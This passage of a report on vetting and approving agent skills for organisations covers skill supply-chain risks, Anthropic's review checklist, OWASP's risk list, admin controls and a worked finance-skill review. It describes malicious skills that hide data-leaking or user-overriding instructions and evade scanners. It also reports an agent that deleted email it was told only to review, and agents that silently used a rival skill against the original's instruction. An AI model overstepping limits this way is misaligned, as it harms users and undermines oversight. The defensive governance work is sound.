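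The best independent evidence comes from health care. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills for Healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 557 healthcare skills from ClawHub from their instructions. The model classified 307 (55%) as able to influence or drive clinical decisions, but only eight as carrying a critical technical risk, such as the ability to run arbitrary code. A skill that only produces text may therefore look harmless to a security team and still affect a patient's treatment. Only 163 of the skills stated any limits on their use. The most popular skill had just 230 installs, so the study shows what such skills could do more than what they have done.

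Gen Agent Trust Hub's *hipaa-compliance* (2026), a security audit on skills.sh, rates a skill with advice on HIPAA as "SAFE" because the skill has no code, makes no network connections, and tells agents to keep patient information out of logs. These are sensible reasons, but a hospital also needs to know whether the advice is right for it. Morgan Lewis points out, for instance, that state privacy laws can matter even where HIPAA doesn't apply.

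In finance, two sound skills can give opposite instructions. *CyberAId* (2026), a proposal for AI-driven security at financial firms, describes how a skill for detecting money laundering might flag activity that a payment-card security skill would dismiss as a routine compliance scan. A bank would need to decide which skill takes priority and be able to explain the decision to an auditor. The proposal raises this as a design problem and does not report a measured failure.

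Evidence from public administration is less direct. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) uses New York City's MyCity chatbot, which was meant to help business owners deal with local bureaucracy, as a warning against assuming, without thorough local testing, that a model's general competence carries over to a particular administrative setting. The chatbot wasn't a skill, but an office that installs a well-reviewed skill without testing it on local rules makes the same assumption.

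The consequences of an attack also differ by sector. *AI Skills as an Emerging Attack Surface in Critical Sectors*, an analysis by Kropotov, Yarochkin and Gelfand for the security company Trend Micro, lists manipulated care decisions in health, sabotaged processes in industry, and fraud and stolen citizens' data in public services. It also warns that a skill's text can be confidential. A cryptocurrency trading skill on GitHub showed the limits at which its automatic safeguards stop trading, so an attacker could design trades to stay just below them. A bank could not safely publish its fraud thresholds, even though a marketing team could publish its house-style skill with little risk. The analysis gives no figures on how often such attacks happen, and Trend Micro sells protection against them.

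### Worse work and displaced skills

In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for tasks that an agent failed with one skill but completed with no skill or with a similar one. They confirmed 125 such failures, only two of which came from a skill that didn't apply to the task. In 82 cases, a relevant skill led the agent to get a required part of the task wrong or leave it out. One agent had to calculate net exports as a percentage of national income but never multiplied by 100, so its figures were 100 times too small.

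In another 182 cases, the agent succeeded but took more than twice as long or used more than twice as many tokens, most often because the skill prompted excessive checking. Dong and colleagues were searching for failures, so their results illustrate the ways skills go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

Sometimes an agent would do better without a skill. *SkillsBench* (2026) describes tasks in which a skill's general recipe replaced a better approach that the agent would have used on its own.

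A new skill can also displace one the organisation depends on. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *One Skill Too Many*, estimate that nearly one in four skills installed in public code projects has a rival there that does the same job. They tested 312 pairs of rivals with three Claude models. Adding the rival lowered use of the original skill by 19.9 percentage points, while adding an unrelated skill lowered it by 5.9 points. Agents completed just as many tasks, so a test that checked only completion would have found no problem.

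In one run, a project's own skill for saving progress notes included an instruction not to commit any work to the project's history. A similar skill was also installed, and the agent used that one instead and committed the work. Users would rarely notice such a switch, because in runs where the agent used the competing skill, its final reply named that skill only 0.9% of the time.

The average loss was modest, with agents meeting 5.6 percentage points fewer of the requirements that only the original skill contained. But at the hospital, one of those requirements might be never to upload patient records. If the hospital's export skill converts letters on the hospital's own server and the publisher's skill replaces it, the nurse still gets a PDF and has no reason to suspect anything.

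Similar descriptions seem to cause more of these mix-ups than the number of skills does. In an experiment in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), the model always chose correctly from 20 distinct skills, but less often when some were similar. Having the agent read both skills may not solve the problem. *One Skill Takes Over* (2026) reports that when an agent has two skills in its context, most of what gets lost from one does not conflict with the other.

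### Testing a skill where people will use it

Anthropic's enterprise guide recommends testing five things before a skill goes into use. The table applies them to the hospital's use of "document-export".

| What to test | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|
| Triggering accuracy | "Share your thoughts on this letter" does not start an export |
| Isolation | The skill works on its own, without files missing from its folder |
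| Coexistence | The hospital's own export skill still runs when it should |
| Instruction following | The agent saves the PDF every time before it reports success |
| Output quality | No page, dose or test result is missing from the PDF |

Publishers can run some of these tests, as NVIDIA does before releasing its skills, but they can't test how a skill coexists with skills they have never seen. The tests also don't replace a check of data and permissions, because the export skill could pass all five while sending patients' letters to a company with no right to receive them.

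For regulated work, the hospital should also check how the agent reached its result. *SIGIL* (2026) treats required checks and their order as part of correct execution in compliance and clinical skills, even when the final output looks acceptable. An agent could produce a complete discharge letter without checking that the test results belong to the right patient.

Anthropic asks authors to supply three to five sample requests per skill, including some that should not trigger it and some ambiguous ones. This is enough to catch a skill that fails most of the time, but not one that fails occasionally. If a skill fails on one request in ten, five tests will miss the fault about 59% of the time, and 30 tests about 4% of the time.

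## What an organisation's own approval has to establish

After someone has read and tested a skill, the organisation still has to decide whether people may use it. A sound approval lets named people use one version of one skill, with stated authority, until a set date. Someone other than the skill's author makes that decision.

Leaving out any of these parts creates a gap. A company that approves "everything from our accounting vendor" has also approved skills the vendor hasn't written yet. If an approval of "document-export" doesn't specify users or access limits, a decision meant for exporting public brochures also covers patients' discharge letters.

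Anthropic says a skill's author should not also be its reviewer. Someone who misunderstood a script while writing it will probably misunderstand it again while checking it. Red Hat wants a second person to read every change, even a senior colleague's one-line edit, because attackers will target whichever account can skip review. It admits that this slows down small projects.

### Why a catalogue entry is not an approval

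Companies often haven't approved every skill in their own catalogues, though employees can easily assume they have. When an administrator imports a marketplace into a ChatGPT workspace, OpenAI adds all the valid plugins in it without a separate approval for each. A daily sync is on by default and can add new plugins later.

According to Anthropic's *Manage plugins for your organization*, Claude organisations start with an Anthropic-built marketplace called Knowledge Work. A company can therefore have a catalogue before anyone there has chosen a plugin. If an owner connects a catalogue to a code repository, each sync replaces all the plugins with the repository's current contents, so anyone who can change the repository may be able to change what colleagues receive.

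Claude also marks skills that an owner has provided to everyone. The mark shows who supplied the skill, but the owner may have uploaded it without reading it. The mark could mislead employees more than a public badge does, because they would expect their company to have considered its own data. A company can reduce the confusion by showing the approved version, reviewer, permitted users and next review date beside each entry, and by removing entries that lack these details.

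### The evidence a reviewer needs

Each premise of the argument from "official" to "safe" needs its own evidence.

| Premise | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The skill comes from its apparent publisher | A link from the publisher's own website, and a source for every copied file |
| Someone competent examined it | The name of a reviewer who understands both the scripts and the work |
| The examination covered everything | A full reading, a list of outside pages, libraries and servers, and a trial in a sandbox |
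| The same files will run | A pin, and a hash that someone checks at installation |
| The skill is acceptable here | Limits on files, accounts and network access, and tests on the team's own work |

The skill also needs a date for its next review and an owner who will respond to changes, or the evidence will gradually go out of date.

For the first premise, Red Hat suggests a five-minute look at the repository to see whether a second person checks changes, whether the publisher issues numbered releases, and whether there is a contact for security reports. Red Hat warns that a determined attacker could pass all these checks. They are useful for judging how carefully someone appears to run the project, but they are a much weaker test than reading the skill.

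Anthropic's review checklist for enterprises has eight steps:

1. Read everything in the folder.
2. Run the scripts in a sandbox and confirm that they do what the skill claims.
3. Look for instructions to ignore safety rules, hide actions, leak data or behave differently for certain inputs.
4. Search the scripts and instructions for network access.
5. Check that the files contain no passwords or access keys.
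6. List every command, file operation and tool that the skill tells the agent to use.
7. Confirm that web addresses lead to the expected domains.
8. Look for instructions that read sensitive data and then send, save or encode it, including in the agent's replies.

Anthropic also lists seven risk indicators and rates five of them as high concerns, including the presence of any script. The harmless "expense-summary" skill would therefore get a high rating because it contains `total.py`. A reviewer can use the ratings to decide where to look first, but not whether to approve a skill.

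Harmful instructions can be hard to spot in ordinary prose. Red Hat groups the warning signs into four kinds:

- **Reach:** the skill reads files or settings that its task doesn't need.
- **Egress:** it sends data elsewhere, perhaps to "validate" or "sync" something.
- **Priority language:** it uses phrases such as "always" or "regardless of" to override the user's request.
- **Framing:** it puts an instruction where readers tend to skim, such as a setup section or an example.

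Legitimate skills can contain all of these, so the reviewer has to ask whether the skill's purpose explains each one. For instance, a skill that checks a configuration file doesn't need to read the user's cloud credentials. A reviewer who can't program can check SKILL.md this way, but not a script.

The sandbox trial should use invented data and fake passwords, and record every connection the skill attempts. A suspicious connection is good evidence against a skill. An uneventful trial proves less, because harmful behaviour may appear only for a particular user, file or date, as OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026) warns. Reading the skill's files can reveal a condition that the trial never met.

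The company then has to record its decision. Anthropic recommends an internal register of each skill's purpose, owner, version, dependencies and latest evaluation. OWASP's suggested inventory includes the hash, the installation date, the person who installed the skill and the last scan result. Neither list includes who approved the skill, for whom, or with what access, so a company would need to add those.

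### The risks that stay with the customer

OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of common software security risks, released version 0.5 of its list for agent skills in June 2026. The last column of the table follows from the measures OWASP recommends, although the list doesn't assign each risk to a single party.

| Risk | Severity | Who can do most about it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | Critical | Marketplaces, by checking and removing them |
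| Supply chain compromise | Critical | Publishers and marketplaces, by protecting accounts and recording changes |
| Over-privileged skills | High | Customers, by limiting access |
| Insecure metadata, such as false names or permissions | High | Marketplaces, by checking publishers' claims |
| Unsafe deserialization, where reading a skill's settings can run code | High | Makers of agent clients |
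| Weak isolation | High | Customers, by choosing where agents run |
| Update drift | Medium | Customers, by controlling versions |
| Poor scanning | Medium | Marketplaces and scanner makers |
| No governance | Medium | Customers, by keeping an inventory and approving skills |
| Cross-platform reuse, where a skill loses protections in another client | Medium | Client makers and customers |

No marketplace can solve the problems of over-privileged skills, weak isolation, update drift or missing governance for its customers. It can display the permissions a skill asks for, but it doesn't issue the customer's passwords or decide which machine runs the agent. It can publish a fix, but customers who have pinned the old version have to install the fix themselves. If a developer leaves a company while a skill is still running with their credentials, only the company can find the skill and stop it.

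OWASP illustrates excessive authority with an incident in which Summer Yue, a researcher at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to review an email inbox without taking any action. The agent deleted large volumes of email before someone stopped it. Read-only access to the inbox would have prevented the deletions, however the agent interpreted its instructions. For the same reason, OWASP recommends separate credentials for each skill and a list of permitted web domains instead of a single switch for network access.

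The last risk in the table is a reason to name the client in each approval. A skill may declare permissions that one client enforces and another ignores, so OWASP recommends checking the skill again before moving it to another client.

The list is more reliable as a set of questions than as a source of statistics. It presents a vulnerability rate of 26.1% as a SkillSpector result, but Liu, Wang and colleagues obtained that figure with their own scanner. It also describes Snyk's 13.4% as a share of seriously flawed skills that simple pattern matching missed, but the figure is the share of all examined skills in which Snyk's scanner found a critical issue.

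### Taking "quarterly-report" through approval

Suppose the company withdraws "quarterly-report" after the overstated revenue figure and puts it through its first proper review. An IT engineer reads the files and an accountant who didn't help write the skill checks the results, because neither could review it competently alone.

The engineer starts with SKILL.md and finds nothing hidden. But line 3 tells the agent to save the report to "the finance drive" without naming a folder, so a draft could end up where the whole company can read it. The analyst adds the name of a restricted folder.

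The `ledger` server is harder to assess because the engineer can't see its code. The engineer confirms that the address belongs to the vendor and that the company's contract covers this use. The server can create accounting entries, which the report doesn't require, so IT replaces the agent's login with one that can only read them. Read-only access doesn't protect against wrong data, so the accountant agrees to compare each report's total with the one in the accounting software.

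The reviewers then test `reconcile.py` on an old quarter whose revenue they know. The company had issued invoices for €1,200,000 and refunds of €45,000, so its revenue was €1,155,000. The script returns €1,200,000. The analyst remembers which repository the script came from, and the engineer finds the author's June correction there.

The company could write its own script or use the corrected one. Its own script would have an in-house maintainer but might contain new mistakes. The engineer reads the corrected script, replaces the old copy with it, and records the corrected script's source and commit identifier so that someone can look for later fixes. The test now returns €1,155,000.

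That leaves the `svc-reports` account, which can read payroll. IT creates a new account that can write only to the report folder, and the analyst puts its name in SKILL.md. But the old account's key is still on the machine where the agent runs, and any script there could use it. IT therefore moves the agent to an isolated environment without that key. Changing only the account name in the skill would have looked like a restriction, but scripts on the agent's machine could still have read payroll.

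The reviewers approve the revised skill and record the decision:

```yaml
skill: quarterly-report, version 2
files: company copy; hash checked at each installation
runs in: the finance team's isolated agent environment
users: four named members of the finance team
access: ledger (read), report folder (write)
blocked: payroll, other folders, all other websites
reviewers: IT engineer and second accountant
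owner: finance analyst
review by: 31 March 2027, or before any change to the above
```

They would have refused the skill if IT could not have kept it away from payroll, even if every line was correct. They would also have refused it if nobody had agreed to own it. In either case, the finance team could still have had the agent write the report's text from figures an accountant had matched by hand.

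If the sales team later asks for the skill, the reviewers can reuse most of their evidence about its source and files. They would need to reassess the users, data and access, but that takes much less time than a full review.

### Curating, verifying, scanning or writing one's own

Companies can divide the work of approval in several ways, and Trail of Bits favours curated catalogues. In *The sorry state of skill distribution*, it strongly discourages using skills.sh, ClawHub and similar marketplaces for agents in sensitive settings, and advises companies to know where their skills come from, pin them, and control who can add or update them. Trail of Bits staff review every plugin in its own catalogue, which it also shares with the public, according to *trailofbits/skills-curated*.

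This gives employees a manageable choice, but someone has to read every new skill and update. If reviews take too long, employees may bypass them. And when another company adopts Trail of Bits' catalogue, it again relies on outsiders who don't know its data or permissions.

Software can help an organisation run a catalogue, but the organisation still has to decide what belongs in it. JFrog's *Stop Treating Coding Agent Plugins Like Settings* (2026) promotes a company registry with fixed versions, access controls and a record of which machines fetched each version. That record would be very useful for removing a bad plugin. JFrog, which sells the registry, still listed security scanning as "coming soon" when it updated the announcement in September.

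Under NVIDIA's approach, the publisher does most of the work by scanning, testing, documenting and signing each skill. This is efficient because the publisher knows its product and one evaluation can serve thousands of customers. Customers still have to check the signature and read the documentation. The main weakness is that the publisher judges its own work, without seeing where customers will use it. The approach also doesn't cover skills from publishers that don't follow it.

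ClawHub and Anthropic use automated scanning, which costs little per skill and covers skills that no person would otherwise read. However, it misses some attacks and raises many false alarms. Trail of Bits argues that no amount of scanning can reliably detect malicious skills, and it built three of its four successful test skills in under an hour. Its tests are strong evidence that an attacker who adapts can get through. But four skills designed to pass don't measure how many ordinary attacks a scanner stops, and scanners with a language model caught most of the malicious skills in Yang and colleagues' main tests. Scanning is therefore a good first filter, as long as a person makes the final decision.

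Hoppe concludes that the best protection is to write skills oneself. Whoever writes a skill knows where the text came from and can leave out anything the task doesn't need. But this takes time, and each company may repeat mistakes that an experienced vendor fixed long ago. A home-made skill can also contain faulty parts from elsewhere, as "quarterly-report" did.

These approaches work better together. A company could write its own skills for its most sensitive work, keep reviewed copies of outside skills for common tasks, and scan both before a person reads them.

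### What a small organisation can enforce with Claude

A small company may have nobody whose job is security. Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) criticises Anthropic for reserving its scanner for the Enterprise plan, which has a minimum of 20 seats. A ten-person company on the Team plan would have to pay for ten unused seats to get the scan.

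The criticism of the scanner is fair, but Novaknown goes too far in claiming that a Team customer can enforce only a ban on employees creating skills. Anthropic's guides from late 2026 describe several other controls.

| Control | Team | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|
| Stop employees creating or uploading skills | Yes | Yes, for everyone or by role |
| Require review before a skill enters the company library | Yes | Yes |
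| Scan skills for malicious content | No | Yes, with exceptions |
| Restrict which plugin marketplaces people can add | Yes | Yes |
| Give a plugin only to certain groups | No | Yes |
| Set rules for Claude Code from Anthropic's website | Yes, one set for everyone | Yes, and they can differ by group |
| Keep an audit log | No, according to Novaknown | Yes |

According to Anthropic, the scanner is on by default for Enterprise organisations that hadn't chosen a setting before 2 October 2026. Enterprise customers can't rely on group access to keep a plugin from someone, because a person in two groups with different settings gets the more permissive one. Anthropic advises restricting a plugin by making it unavailable to the whole organisation and then granting it to the groups that need it.

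A Team customer has two reasonable ways to set up these controls. The stricter one is to switch off user-created skills, which limits employees to Anthropic's built-in skills and those an owner provides. An employee who wants another skill sends the folder to an owner, and a second person reads it before the owner uploads it. Claude doesn't enforce that second reading. An owner's upload reaches everyone immediately, whether or not anyone else has read it.

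The switch covers skills that people create in Claude or upload to it, so a developer may still be able to copy a skill folder onto a laptop for Claude Code. Rubinlake's *Claude Code Plugin Marketplace Trial* describes a central setting, `strictPluginOnlyCustomization`, that can limit Claude Code to skills from plugins or from the company's managed settings. The company can then restrict plugins to approved marketplaces.

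The looser arrangement lets employees write skills for themselves but requires review before publication. Administrators can't read the files of these personal skills, so the company accepts some risk to let people experiment. It should also switch off direct sharing between colleagues. Anthropic explains that when the author edits a shared skill, recipients automatically get the new version the next time they use it. Employees who use a reviewed skill from the company library stay on the approved version until a reviewer accepts the next one.

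When an owner sets a list of permitted marketplaces, Claude doesn't recheck marketplaces that people have already added, so the owner should then remove any unwanted ones by hand. Claude also doesn't apply the list to plugin files that people upload, but the owner can stop uploads by switching off user-created skills. GitHub (2026) introduced a similar list for Copilot's Business and Enterprise customers in June, as a public preview.

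Claude Code can also start without a company's central rules. According to Anthropic's *Server-managed settings*, this happens by default when a computer has never received the rules and can't reach Anthropic's server. A company can make Claude Code refuse to start until it has fetched the current rules, but then a network failure prevents people from starting it. These rules also don't reach Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, although the marketplace list still applies there, according to Anthropic's *Managed settings*.

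Settings are no substitute for reading a skill, so even a small company needs one person to propose it and another to review it. If neither can understand a script in the skill, the safest choice is to refuse it or find one without scripts. They should also check which accounts and tools the agent can reach, even if the skill has no scripts.

Reviewing skills takes time, so an organisation has good reason to keep its catalogue short. If each skill needs a two-hour first review and two one-hour reviews later that year, ten skills take 40 hours in the first year. A hundred take 400 hours, about ten weeks of one person's full-time work.
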